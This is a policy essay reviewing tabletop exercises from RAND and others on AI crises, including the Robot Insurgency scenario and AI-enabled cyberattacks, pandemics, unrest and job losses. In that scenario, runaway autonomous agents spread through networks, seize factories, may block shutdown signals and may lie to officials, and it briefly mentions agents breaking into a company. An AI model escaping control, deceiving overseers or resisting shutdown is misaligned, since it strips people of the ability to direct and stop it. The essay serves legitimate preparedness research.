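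RAND later included Cyber Surprise among the five scenarios in its report on loss of control, which covers 26 games that it ran between June 2025 and February 2026. The main problem in the Robot Insurgency scenario is working out whether an escaped AI is responsible. This is harder in Cyber Surprise, because an American committee that suspected a runaway Chinese system would need to hear from the Chinese engineers who built it, just when many committee members wanted to attack the engineers' work.

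### Plans that nobody had written

The players repeatedly said the government needed clearer playbooks before a crisis like this. They wanted guidance on protecting critical infrastructure, managing economic disruption and coordinating responses with allies.

All three subjects concern limiting the damage, but many players wanted to go on the offensive. An attack on LING MAO would also need preparation, which would be easier before a crisis. Under American law, for instance, a covert operation by an intelligence agency requires a written finding by the president and a report to Congress, while the armed forces carry out cyber operations under separate authorities. A committee that wanted to sabotage a Chinese data centre within days would have to choose between these routes, decide what to tell Taiwan and Japan, and warn American banks to expect retaliation without revealing why.

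RAND also worked through scenarios of AI-enabled cyberattack in workshops in 2025. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) discuss AI that can plan and carry out offensive cyber operations. They say nobody knows exactly what such systems will be able to do or when, but that policymakers should expect malicious actors to use them. They advise governments to set up a framework now for making decisions about these threats, so that they can prevent some attacks and reduce the harm from others.

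A framework of this kind suits Cyber Surprise because the United States notices that it is losing access to Chinese networks before anyone attacks an American bank. A government could decide beforehand that an unexplained loss of access on this scale will trigger steps such as an emergency review of American software and a request for AI companies to report what their own models can do. Officials would then start on the no-regret actions while they argued about the rest. Hodgson and colleagues recommend their approach for malicious actors in general, so a government could also use it if the attacker turned out to be a criminal group.

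### What a scripted China can show

The six runs of Cyber Surprise are fairly good evidence that experienced Americans who believe they are losing a decisive capability will seriously consider attacking first, even without proof of who is responsible. They are poor evidence of how China would respond, because the script determined its behaviour.

The organisers had written the second wave of events before the exercise, so a group that recommended sabotage in the first turn would face the same attacks a week later as a group that recommended restraint. The first group could easily mistake the attacks for Chinese retaliation, and the second could wrongly conclude that restraint had failed. A team playing China might have responded to sabotage by attacking Taiwan, hitting American companies or quietly restoring LING MAO from a backup. It might also have offered talks, and players facing a scripted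 opponent never had to decide whether to trust such an offer.

Tsunami, another RAND game, is more broadly about how developing and deploying AGI would affect relations between states (*Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami*, 2025). In the game, national leaders have to develop AGI and bring it into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural challenges.

Cyber Surprise leaves out how countries adopt AGI. Suppose two countries build it within a few months of each other. One government immediately puts it into factories, offices and the armed forces, and then has to deal with millions of newly unemployed people. The other moves slowly and keeps its voters content, but watches its rival's army improve. Neither leader can tell whether trouble at home will make the other more cautious or more aggressive abroad. A committee that meets for two hours about a cyberattack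 has no occasion to discuss this, although the pace of adoption could determine which country ends up stronger.

RAND draws lessons from Tsunami about how nations might behave while they develop and deploy AGI, and about how to design games on policy problems like this one. It wants the game to explore the uncertainties that AGI may bring and to "begin illuminating" its effects on geopolitics. These modest aims are sensible, because players have to imagine both the technology and the society that has adopted it, and nobody has experience of either.

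It is unclear from RAND's public description whether a separate team plays each country in Tsunami. This matters more for escalation than any other rule. Live teams with secret plans would meet Schelling's condition for a game, and a misunderstanding between them could grow into a crisis that neither side wanted. If a facilitator decides how the rivals behave, the players can still learn which problems compete for a leader's attention, but any spiral of threats will reflect the facilitator's idea of how states behave. If Americans play the Chinese leadership, even live teams may give Beijing an American view of what counts as a provocation.

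CSIS tried another solution on July 21, 2026, when it had an AI agent play Beijing in Red Kraken, a scenario that began in the summer of 2027. Unlike the script of Cyber Surprise, an agent can respond to what the players do, and the organisers can run it many times at little cost. Its training on past Chinese operations helps it predict how Chinese hackers would attack. That training is less useful for predicting what Xi Jinping would do after American agents had sabotaged China's most valuable AI system, because none of those operations followed such sabotage.

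### Would both sides attack first?

RAND has since built a game around the question that the Cyber Surprise players raised. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when a competitor in the AI race would resort to a cyberattack or military force to slow its rival down. The researchers also study how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. They present their results so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

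In Two Moonshots, players who believed a first-mover advantage would last gave more aggressive advice, and players in Cyber Surprise who feared a lasting shift in power reasoned similarly. But in those games, a player's beliefs and advice came out of the same discussion, so a hawkish player might have adopted the belief to support the advice. A better test would give otherwise identical groups different briefings, some saying that a rival's lead would last and others that it would fade within a year, and compare how often groups with each briefing chose to attack.

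A mathematical approach avoids the problem of how to play China by giving both countries a set of possible actions and a value for each result. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions. It finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. It also examines the effect of possible preemptive strikes.

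A simple case shows how two governments could end up sabotaging each other's AI programmes. Suppose each would rather sabotage the other's programme than leave it alone, whatever the other does. If China holds back, American sabotage gives the United States a lead. If China is already sabotaging American laboratories, American sabotage at least slows China as well. China reasons the same way, so both sides do it, even if both would have been better off had neither started. Each government has a reason to hold back if sabotage is likely to bring a military response that would do it more harm than the lead is worth. But a government that expects to suffer that response anyway gains little by waiting.

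Root's result agrees with the advice in Cyber Surprise, which makes the players' willingness to attack seem less dependent on who happened to take part. But a model of this kind includes only the choices and values its designer puts in, and the simple case above assumes that each government knows who attacked it, which nobody knew in Cyber Surprise. A third party that wanted the United States and China to sabotage each other would have needed only to attack a few banks at the right moment and let the players blame Beijing.

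## Robot Insurgency: AI agents that nobody controls

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, a runaway AI is behind the attack. Players in Cyber Surprise could not rule out that explanation or two others. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, players have to advise the president without knowing whether the attack came from China, terrorists or software acting on its own. They learn the cause in the second turn.

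The scenario opens in late 2025 or early 2026 with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruptions across the country. American intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world but can't say who is behind them. The government is already weighing military options against the states that seem to be implicated and considering whether to shut down digital systems.

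A week later, the committee hears that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through machines worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and nobody knows what they are trying to achieve.

Smith and colleagues wrote the scenario to cover both a large AI-assisted cyberattack by a state and a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily stop them. They considered the two dangers related because a runaway agent would at first have to act through computer networks, as a hacker does. They gave more weight to loss of control because it could do very great harm.

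In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The second turn of Robot Insurgency is an extreme case of this. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned the same month that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more time into safeguards. The 2026 International AI Safety Report was more cautious, finding early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at a level that could enable a loss of control. It was published in February, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

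### Three suspects and three incompatible responses

All four groups spent much of the first turn trying to work out who was responsible, especially whether China was involved. The table shows the response players thought each suspect called for. The last column, on the consequences of a mistake, is an inference from the scenario.

| Suspect | Response players favoured | China's part in it | If the committee has the wrong suspect |
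|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, so as to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent | The United States starts a confrontation with a country whose help it may need within days |
| **Terrorists** | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member | Investigators look for people while software spreads, or the attacker joins the coalition |
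| **Rogue AI** | Work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading | Essential partner | The United States shows the attacker which of its networks are weakest |

Players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise rapidly against China in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea while seeking deep cooperation with it against a rogue AI, and they regarded the two responses as mutually exclusive.

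Mobilising against China and cooperating with it on a lockdown would each undermine the other. If the United States sent ships and aircraft towards Taiwan, Beijing would see them coming, and Chinese officials would have to decide whether to tell a government that seemed to be preparing for war which Chinese networks had failed. Cooperation would also require the United States to disclose its own failed networks, and no president would order that while he suspected China of the attack. In a slower crisis, a government could try one course and switch if it proved mistaken. Here both depend on speed, because mobilisation is meant to pre-empt China and a lockdown is meant to outrun the agents.

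Uncertainty about who was responsible gave players a reason to wait. But players in all four runs also asked what similar attacks might follow in the coming days, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. The committee could therefore feel compelled to act forcefully before it knew whom to act against. The time pressure in Robot Insurgency comes from the prospect of more deaths, whereas in Cyber Surprise it came from the United States losing its access to Chinese networks.

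Both problems would be easier if technicians could quickly find the weakness that the attackers had used. They could then estimate how many other American systems share it, and so how bad the next attack might be, and they might also find clues to the attacker's identity. Players across all the runs wanted the government to invest in faster analysis and attribution of AI-enabled attacks.

Players worried about China even if it was not behind the cyberattack, since any hostile state might take advantage of the United States while it was dealing with the attack. They asked for flexible ways to deter such opportunism, which makes the choice a little less stark than the table suggests. A private warning to Beijing, or a higher alert for forces already in the region, would be easier to combine with a request for help than sending a fleet toward Taiwan. Players also wanted the two governments to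 set up a back channel on rogue AI before any crisis, so that officials on both sides would already know each other and the subject.

### What the second briefing leaves open

The committee learns from the second briefing that uncontrolled agents carried out the attack. It still doesn't know who built them, or whether somebody released them on purpose and then lost control.

Players wanted to be able to answer both questions. If a Chinese laboratory had lost the agents by accident, its engineers would know more than anyone about how to stop them, and Washington would badly need the engineers to share what they knew. If the Chinese military had launched the agents as a weapon, Beijing would have a strong reason to hide their origin, even while they were harming China too. If the agents came from an American company, the United States would be asking China to help clean up an American accident,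 and would have to decide how soon to admit it.

The players received their answer after one week, as scripted. A real committee might wait longer or hear conflicting answers from different agencies. In seven other games, in which China exploited unrest inside the United States, RAND found that players struggled to decide who was responsible in time to act on the decision.

### Actions that made sense whoever was responsible

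Because so much depended on attribution, the players looked for steps they could take without it. These are the no-regret actions they identified:

- Strengthen cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and around military assets such as command, control and communications systems.
- Isolate data centres that attackers may have compromised.
- Draw up plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

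Isolating a data centre is useful whether the suspect is a human hacker or an AI agent. It cuts hackers off from the machines they are using and stops an agent on those machines from copying itself elsewhere. It also preserves the agent's files for investigators, whereas wiping the machines or bombing the building would destroy them. But isolation harms everyone whose records or services run there, which could include hospitals and banks.

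Isolation works best when the agents are in a few places, so the committee would have to order it in the first turn, on weak evidence. By the second turn the agents are everywhere. Many players thought an effective response at that point might be nearly impossible if the attacker really was a rogue AI, so they put most of their hopes in capabilities that the government would have to build before the crisis.

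The third item on the list is only a plan. To carry it out, the government would have to disable machines that people own and use, and the players were far from sure it could.

### What players thought the United States could not do

Many players thought current American capabilities were insufficient to respond to an attack of this type, whoever was behind it. The next table lists the gaps they saw, though they were more definite about some than others.

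| What players wanted to do | How they judged the United States today |
|---|---|
| Shut down selected machines and infrastructure | Poor at it, with neither the plans nor the means to find and track compromised systems |
| Know what to unplug first | The players did not know, and fell back on a general list of sectors |
| Analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly | Needs much more capacity, and most of the expertise is in private companies |
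| Understand the agents' aims and communicate with them | No method available |
| Attack the agents | Wanted to, but unsure how |
| Restore essential services | Existing systems might be beyond recovery, so separate backups are needed |

All four groups tried shutdowns. The script had already introduced the idea, because the fictional government was considering a shutdown when the game began. All four groups also questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown at all, which is more telling.

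A total shutdown would stop the infected machines but also cut off water and electricity, so players wanted to switch off only the riskiest systems. To do that, officials need to know which vehicles, robots and control systems are in use, which of them have the weakness, and who can turn them off. A committee could not assemble that information in an afternoon. For infrastructure, the players turned to the Department of Homeland Security's 16 critical sectors, which include energy, water, finance, food and health care and together make up a large part of the economy. Disconnecting all of them would amount to the total shutdown the players were trying to avoid. They wanted a list detailed enough to show which pumping station to disconnect first and how to do it without cutting off a city's water.

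They also wanted to know how each emergency measure would affect the economy and daily life. They expected serious side effects but had no estimates of them, so they could not tell whether a given shutdown would do more harm than the attack it was meant to prevent.

Private companies make, sell and operate most of the machines, and many of the robots are imported. The US government can order an American operator to stop its vehicles, but it may have to ask a foreign manufacturer to send the command that disables a robot. If the manufacturer is Chinese, even the targeted shutdown depends on US relations with China, which a mobilisation would ruin.

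### Shutdown switches

Two groups discussed shutdown switches, both while backcasting to the time before the crisis. If every robot and self-driving car had a switch, officials could stop the dangerous ones. Players worried about security, civil rights and whether so many manufacturers would cooperate.

The security problem is that whoever controls a switch that works over the internet can turn off every machine that has one. A hacker who gained control of it could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent, and an agent already inside a machine could block the signal. For this reason, some players suggested building physical switches into the machines. A factory worker can easily reach a switch on a robot arm, but it is much harder to reach one on a lorry moving through traffic or a drone in the air. The civil rights objection applies mainly to remote switches, since a government that can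 stop any car can also stop its critics' cars.

Whichever design is better, manufacturers would have to install it years before anyone needed it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study that did not rely on games, likewise urges governments and developers to adopt secure-by-design principles, which means building protection into a product from the start.

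Players in all four runs also asked for backups of essential systems in areas such as finance, food and health care. Operators would have to keep these backups off the network so that the agents could not reach them, and test them from time to time.

Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials could not trust their phones or e-mail, even though this problem affects almost everything else the players wanted to do. The government would need to talk to robot manufacturers, power companies, allies and Beijing, and the agents might be able to listen to the calls, block them or fake the voice at the other end.

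### Reading, addressing and attacking the agents

Once the players knew they were facing AI agents, they wanted technicians to capture copies and study them. The government could see little of the agents' behaviour directly, so it would rely on the owners of the affected networks to report it. It might also need AI companies to do the analysis, since they may have better tools.

The players also had to guess the agents' aims, because the agents never stated them. They concluded that they needed to understand a rogue AI's motives and psychology better to communicate with it. Knowing that the agents were after computing power, for example, would let the committee predict that they would target data centres and chip factories, and perhaps lure them somewhere. If the agents were still following a person's instruction, finding that person might help more than any weapon.

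Talking to the agents would be harder than the players' request suggests. An agent that evades its operators might also lie, so officials would learn more from what it did, such as which factories it took, than from what it told them. Officials also might not know whether they were addressing one agent or many, and Smith and colleagues describe the attacker both ways. A single system that coordinates all its copies could in principle keep a bargain, but if thousands of copies act separately, an agreement with one might not bind the others.

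All four groups wanted to counterattack in the second turn. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics with a burst of energy. These weapons would also damage the hospitals, pumps and power stations that the players wanted to save, and copies of the agents outside their range would survive. Players also asked for rules of engagement, which tell commanders when they may use force and against whom. Nobody has written any for an opponent that exists mainly as software on other people's computers. For instance, it isn't clear whether American forces could destroy a data centre in a friendly country because copies of the agents were running there.

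Some players in each run argued that only AI could defend against such attacks, and they wanted a playbook for continuing AI research and development during the crisis. This conflicts with isolating data centres, which AI companies need to build the defensive systems. The committee would have to decide which data centres were uncompromised, and whether it trusted a new AI system enough to release it into the same networks. Rapid analysis of AI models, which also interested players, would be needed for the defensive system as well as the attacking one.

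### What to ask of the public

Two groups discussed the public at length. In the first turn they mainly wanted to prevent panic. In the second they considered what people might do to protect themselves, and disagreed about what the government should encourage. Some thought the danger was great enough to justify something like civil defence, with citizens destroying machines that might be a threat. Others said vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis and could make the damage worse.

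Neither group settled the matter, but both agreed that the government would need a message ready. The disagreement is tied to the missing inventory, because without one officials cannot tell people which dangerous machines to smash and which useful ones to spare.

### RAND's wider report on loss of control

In October 2026, RAND published its synthesis of 26 loss-of-control games, which used five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise. The other four are Business and Civil Society, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, and Remote Control, which RAND's published summary identifies only by name. Robot Insurgency is not one of the five.

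RAND's synthesis differs from Robot Insurgency mainly in scope. Smith and colleagues asked what a committee of American cabinet members should do about runaway agents, and the economy and the public came up mostly as side effects of its decisions. RAND's synthesis deals with a period in which "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse", so the loss of control over AI is one of three failures that could happen together. A government that had lost the public's trust would find it harder to get people to obey a shutdown order.

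RAND wrote the synthesis for company leaders and civil society organisations as well as policymakers. This addresses a weakness in the committee format. In Robot Insurgency, the players have authority over the armed forces and the diplomats, but the machines, the networks and most of the AI experts belong to organisations not represented in the exercise. An electricity company might have to decide whether to disconnect a suspicious system hours before any cabinet met.

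RAND again drew key issues, capabilities and playbooks from the pooled games, and it separates the preparations needed before a loss of control from the decisions that matter most once one begins. In Robot Insurgency, officials would need to inventory machines beforehand so that they could order a data centre isolated in the first hours. Otherwise, they would have to compile the inventory while the agents spread.

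RAND's synthesis on economic and societal impacts, which draws on games about job losses, supports one of the central demands of the Robot Insurgency players, a ready-made arrangement with AI companies. It calls for playbooks on dealing with dominant AI firms, from information sharing to emergency intervention. Games from the Business and Civil Society scenario appear in both this synthesis and the loss-of-control synthesis, so the two aren't independent. Neither includes the Robot Insurgency scenario, so its four groups arrived at the demand separately, although only 17 of their 50 players were current or former officials.

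More games of the same kind would probably lengthen the list of things players want, but would not show whether having those things would change anyone's decision. To test this, Smith and colleagues proposed rerunning Robot Insurgency with players who can analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure, and giving future groups draft playbooks to criticise. If players who learn in the first turn that a rogue AI is responsible still want to mobilise against China, faster attribution would be less useful than the first four groups believed.

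## Games about pandemics, job losses and domestic unrest

In three other sets of RAND's Day After exercises, the crisis is a pandemic, a foreign campaign that exploits anger about AI, or mass job losses. Hospitals, employers and city police would probably be dealing with any of these before the cabinet met.

### A pandemic that starts by accident

The Viral Uplift scenario opens with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, which spreads around the world. Several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues ran the scenario ten times with a total of 119 players, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. The players had to respond to the pandemic and prevent anyone from deliberately starting a second one.

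Their advice depended heavily on whether they saw AI as a force multiplier or a game changer for biological threats. A force multiplier makes people who are already capable more effective, and intelligence agencies already watch most of the dangerous ones. A game changer might give the capability to people who otherwise could not have it. There are too many of them to watch, so the AI models look like the better place to intervene.

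Players disagreed about whether to restrict models or target particular actors. A restriction on a model applies to everyone who uses it, including people no agency has heard of. But it may hinder scientists working on a vaccine, and it doesn't cover foreign companies' models or those anyone can already download. Targeting particular actors doesn't interfere with research, but the government has to know who they are, and an accidental release could come from an unsuspected laboratory.

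Shenk and colleagues report that players thought the government would need both containment and resilience, although containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible. The players therefore prioritized resilience. They wanted more medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments, along with partnerships with private companies and better ways to detect threats.

They also debated what should count as a threshold for escalation, and what might deter other states from pursuing such weapons. Deterrence is awkward here because it works by threatening to punish a choice, and the pandemic in this scenario began by accident. If the United States punished the responsible country severely, the next government to lose control of a virus would have a reason to hide it, and other countries would lose the weeks in which warning helps most. If the United States did little, states racing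 for similar weapons might conclude that they would face few consequences.

The players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. Surveillance is worth having whether a virus comes from a weapons programme, a laboratory accident or nature. The players also wanted the government to monitor who was acquiring the technology and to do more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

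RAND ran the scenario ten times, so the ranking is less likely to reflect one persuasive player. It may still reflect the script, because people who have just heard that a pandemic is under way, a few years after COVID-19, will naturally wish for an earlier warning.

A Principals Committee could not create such a system by ordering it, because hospitals and state health departments collect most of the information in the United States, and the states share much of it with the federal government voluntarily.

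### A campaign that feeds on public anger

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs a coordinated information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about losing jobs to AI and fears about its safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who again acted as the Principals Committee, included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers.

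They concluded that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough. In Cyber Surprise, players who wanted to attack had a target, the Chinese system LING MAO. Societal Warfare has no single system whose loss would end the crisis. American hackers might take down a network of fake accounts, but the people who had lost their jobs would be just as angry.

Attribution is also harder than in a cyberattack, because the committee has to distinguish protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage while all four are happening. A woman demonstrating outside a data centre may have read something a Chinese agent wrote but come because her employer replaced her with software. If the government calls the demonstration a Chinese operation, it insults her and gives her another reason to distrust the government. But if it waits until it can tell agents from citizens, the physical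 attacks may come first. American law also protects the demonstrators' right to speak, even when a foreign government approves of what they say.

Players thought China's messages worked mainly because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. If so, correcting false claims would achieve little. But this is the judgement of people playing cabinet members. No ordinary members of the public took part, so the researchers could not observe their reactions, and the organisers had decided beforehand that the campaign would lead to a crisis.

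The organisers had also decided that China was behind the unrest. This gives players a useful problem, but a real government will face unrest over AI that has little or nothing to do with China. An official who has rehearsed only foreign-backed unrest may be too quick to suspect a foreign enemy in a labour dispute.

RAND recommends several responses that the government would have to prepare in advance:

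- Agencies should be able to share information and establish responsibility quickly, with clear rules about who has authority over a campaign that mixes propaganda with violence.
- The government should have asymmetric options, which are responses of a different kind from the attack, and a clear strategy for escalation.
- The United States and its allies should attribute attacks jointly, coordinate export controls and reduce their dependence on single suppliers.
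- Officials should treat public trust as a national security priority, by supporting retraining, AI literacy and stronger communities, and by seeking credible safety commitments from AI companies.

Joint attribution might reduce distrust as well as help diplomacy, since some people who wouldn't believe Washington alone may believe several governments that examined the evidence separately. Retraining and safety commitments would take much longer to affect opinion, so a committee that first discussed them after an attack on a data centre would be years late.

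### Job losses, tax revenue and powerful companies

The largest set of these games starts with economic damage. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* pools 26 games from the Economic Crisis scenario and the Business and Civil Society scenario, which RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. The players were more varied than a typical mock cabinet. They included former officials, executives, heads of civil society groups, think tank staff and AI policy specialists, and some came from Europe and Asia.

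In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs much faster than retraining schemes, unemployment systems or job programmes could respond. The speed of the losses matters as much as their number. Hypothetically, if AI displaced ten million workers evenly over ten years, and the economy could move one million a year into new work, everyone would find a new job within about a year. If the same losses all happened within two years, eight million people would still be out of work at the end of the second year, and the last of them would wait another eight years.

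Players also saw that the government would have less money to help workers who lost their jobs. The United States raises most of its federal revenue from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls. If a company pays 100 people $80,000 each and the government collects a quarter of that, the government gets $2 million. If the company then replaces those workers with an AI service costing $3 million, its profit rises by $5 million, and the government gets $1.05 million of that at the 21 percent corporate tax rate. The government may recover some of the difference from the AI supplier and from shareholders, but some of them may pay their taxes abroad. It would also face claims for unemployment benefits from the 100 workers.

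If AI made the economy grow fast enough, tax receipts could rise even if a smaller share of income went to wages. The players worried about the years before that growth arrives, and about a tax system that collects too little from whoever gains from it.

RAND proposes tools that would work without a new act of Congress during the crisis. The government would monitor the labour market in real time, and emergency spending that Congress had already authorised would begin when job losses passed a set threshold. A small precedent is the joint federal and state programme that extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate gets high enough. Setting the threshold would be difficult, since a low one could release large sums during an ordinary recession and a high one could delay help until many families had spent their savings.

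RAND also wants governments to test larger changes, such as shorter working weeks, universal basic income, national service and more jobs in care work, while there is time to learn from them. It recommends international coordination on AI taxation and trade measures because a company facing a new tax in one country might move its profits to another.

Third, players feared that a few AI companies controlling the technology could resist oversight, capture the political process and accumulate enough wealth to destabilise democratic government. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted closer partnerships with such companies for their experts and tools. Both groups could be right, because a government that needs a company to analyse rogue software, supply its armed forces and provide a large share of its tax revenue will find it hard to fine or break up that company.

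The players' near-unanimity on job losses doesn't mean that mass unemployment is likely. Girven describes the platform's aim as preparedness, not prediction, and these scenarios were about disruption from the start. RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes before its researchers reviewed the result, so the synthesis reflects common opinions better than unusual ones that a single player may have argued well.

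### Faster adoption or slower

The players did not resolve how quickly the United States should adopt AI. Hurrying to keep pace with China could worsen instability at home, but slowing down risks losing economic and geopolitical ground.

Each choice can also cause part of the danger it is meant to avoid. Rapid adoption could strengthen American industry and the armed forces, but the resulting unemployment would create the grievances that China exploits in Societal Warfare. The country could then be ahead in AI and still be easier to destabilise. Slow adoption would give workers more time, but it might not save their jobs. If Chinese manufacturers used AI to cut their prices, American factories that had kept their staff might lose customers and close.

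As in Two Moonshots, first-mover advantage matters a great deal. A player who thinks a lost lead can't be regained will be more willing to risk unrest to move faster.

There are at least three ways to soften the dilemma, and all have problems. One is for the government to adopt AI quickly where the rivalry is most direct, such as in cyberdefence, and discourage rapid replacement of workers elsewhere. But cyberdefence is a small part of the economy, and officials don't decide when an insurance company replaces its claims department with AI.

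The government could also let companies adopt AI as fast as they like and use the gains to support the people who lose out. This would work only if it could tax the gains, and players thought the present system would fail to do that. The companies that profited most would also be best able to resist a new tax.

The United States and China could also agree to slow AI adoption together, since Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear mass unemployment. Checking such an agreement would be even harder than checking a limit on AI research. Inspectors might be able to monitor a few dozen large data centres, but adoption takes place in millions of offices, shops and factories.

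### Who would have to act first

In these scenarios, people outside the Principals Committee would probably see the trouble first and have to respond. The entries in the table are inferences from the scenarios and from how American government usually works.

| Shock | Who would probably notice first | What they could do at once | What they would need from Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Hospitals and state health departments | Isolate patients and restrict gatherings | Intelligence on where the virus came from, and vaccines |
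| Attacks on AI infrastructure | Local police and the companies that own the sites | Secure the sites and look for suspects | Evidence about links to attacks in other states or to China |
| Mass job losses | Employers, then state unemployment offices | Delay redundancies and pay ordinary benefits | Money, since almost every state has to balance its budget |

RAND found critical gaps in coordination between federal and state authorities in Societal Warfare. State and local officials may have to respond to such a campaign without clear communication with federal agencies or an understanding of the systems involved. For example, a county police chief called to a fire at a data centre might not know what its computers were for, or that similar fires had started in two other states that night. A federal agency might have intelligence connecting the fires but be unable to share it because it is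 classified and the chief has no clearance. RAND recommends naming clear leaders for campaigns that cross state lines.

The players RAND lists for Societal Warfare include former federal officials but nobody from a state or local government. These players were well placed to notice that federal officials didn't know whom to call. A governor's staff might have described a different problem, such as too many federal agencies calling at once.

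Emergency spending that started automatically in Washington could still be delayed in the states, which run the American unemployment insurance system. When Congress increased benefits in the spring of 2020, many states' old computer systems struggled with the claims, and people waited weeks for payment.

In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage these risks in time, and describe what businesses and civil society could do under existing laws. They draw on published research, interviews and five RAND tabletop exercises. AI developers could set up separate risk departments with formal ways to report danger. Smaller companies could start by making an executive responsible for AI, listing where they use it and making sure a person can override it in important decisions. Large customers, investors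 and insurers could reward developers for safe practices.

These measures would help more with accidents than with unemployment. Insurers have a financial reason to care whether a client's AI system causes damage, but not whether the client keeps its staff. Cibralic and colleagues suggest that employers, unions, charities and professional bodies plan for job changes and invest in retraining. An employer that pays for this voluntarily has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, so companies under the most pressure to cut jobs may be least able to afford it.

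Cibralic and colleagues also want these organisations to give the public credible information about AI, which the government may be unable to do alone. A vaccine protects few people if most refuse it, and people who think the government is lying are unlikely to believe its announcement that China organised a campaign. AI companies would also struggle to persuade people who distrust them. A union that had won retraining for its members before the redundancies began would have a better chance of persuading them that a rumour was false.

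## Exercises with European and Canadian officials

Most of the world's leading AI companies are subject to US law. This gives the president whom RAND's American players advise authority over them that a German chancellor or Canadian prime minister lacks. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that European AI companies are six to 12 months behind the most advanced ones and that Europe has 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. European and Canadian officials may face a crisis over a model whose developer they can't summon, inspect or close down.

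Shamir and colleagues describe exercises with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The organisers gave each government a leading AI company of its own, then introduced a competitor that the government could not control.

### The national champion

In the scenario, the state has publicly backed and funded the company that developed FlowGPT, a model criminals are now using for large-scale cyberattacks. The 15 to 20 officials in each mock cabinet had to decide how to respond.

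In Two Moonshots, an American company asks Washington for support. The FlowGPT cabinet is in the position of a government that granted such a request a few years earlier. Officials saw that acting against the company would mean admitting that the government had failed to supervise it. The government would also suffer politically and economically, because the company was a strategic asset. A cabinet in this position can easily delay by asking the company for better filters, which is a reasonable request and the one that embarrasses ministers least.

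German officials have previously protected a prominent company for too long. In 2019, after press reports of fraud at the payments company Wirecard, the financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists. Wirecard collapsed the next year with 1.9 billion euros missing. Ministers in the FlowGPT scenario would have even more reason to hesitate to act against the company, because they had put public money into it.

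In France, the obvious counterpart is Mistral, a Paris company whose chatbot President Emmanuel Macron urged the public to download in February 2025. An official who has spent years promoting such a company may find it hard to imagine restricting it, so it helps to rehearse the decision with a fictional company.

### Relying on the developer's word

The officials could not reliably test FlowGPT themselves, so they depended on whatever risk assessment the company chose to give them. Players in Two Moonshots had to allow for exaggeration, whereas a company whose model is helping criminals has a reason to understate the model's abilities.

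The company's best defence would be that the criminals could have done the same damage with another tool, which might be true. To find out, investigators would need the company's records of what the criminals asked for, and outside testers would need to try similar attacks with and without the model.

Few governments collect this kind of evidence. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), in a white paper on AI and cyberattacks, argues that the most serious gap in governing these risks is the lack of evidence of actual misuse. Over the past three years, most effort has gone into assessing what models can do before their release. The Forum says policymakers can now assume, for most purposes, that attackers use AI, and should ask how much it adds to what attackers could already do.

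The officials wanted independent experts who could evaluate a model's risks, as well as fixed arrangements for developers to share information with the government. They saw public funding and government contracts as leverage. A ministry could, for example, make access for its testers a condition of a grant. The ministry should set this condition before it pays the grant, because threatening to withdraw the money during a crisis may damage the company whose engineers the government needs.

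The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, helped develop the exercise, so the conclusion in favour of independent testing is not surprising. But the American players in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran without the institute, asked for much the same thing.

### When cyberattacks become a national crisis

Officials in the FlowGPT sessions also argued about whether they were in a crisis. Shamir and colleagues found that, without triggers agreed beforehand, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

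Robot Insurgency opens with an attack so deadly that it is clearly a crisis, even without a definition. Criminals using an AI model are more likely to cause a growing number of incidents like those the police already handle, such as a hospital losing its booking system one week and a food distributor paying a ransom the next. Calling these incidents a national crisis matters because it brings in ministers and, in many countries, emergency money and powers, while routine problems stay with the police and the national cyber agency.

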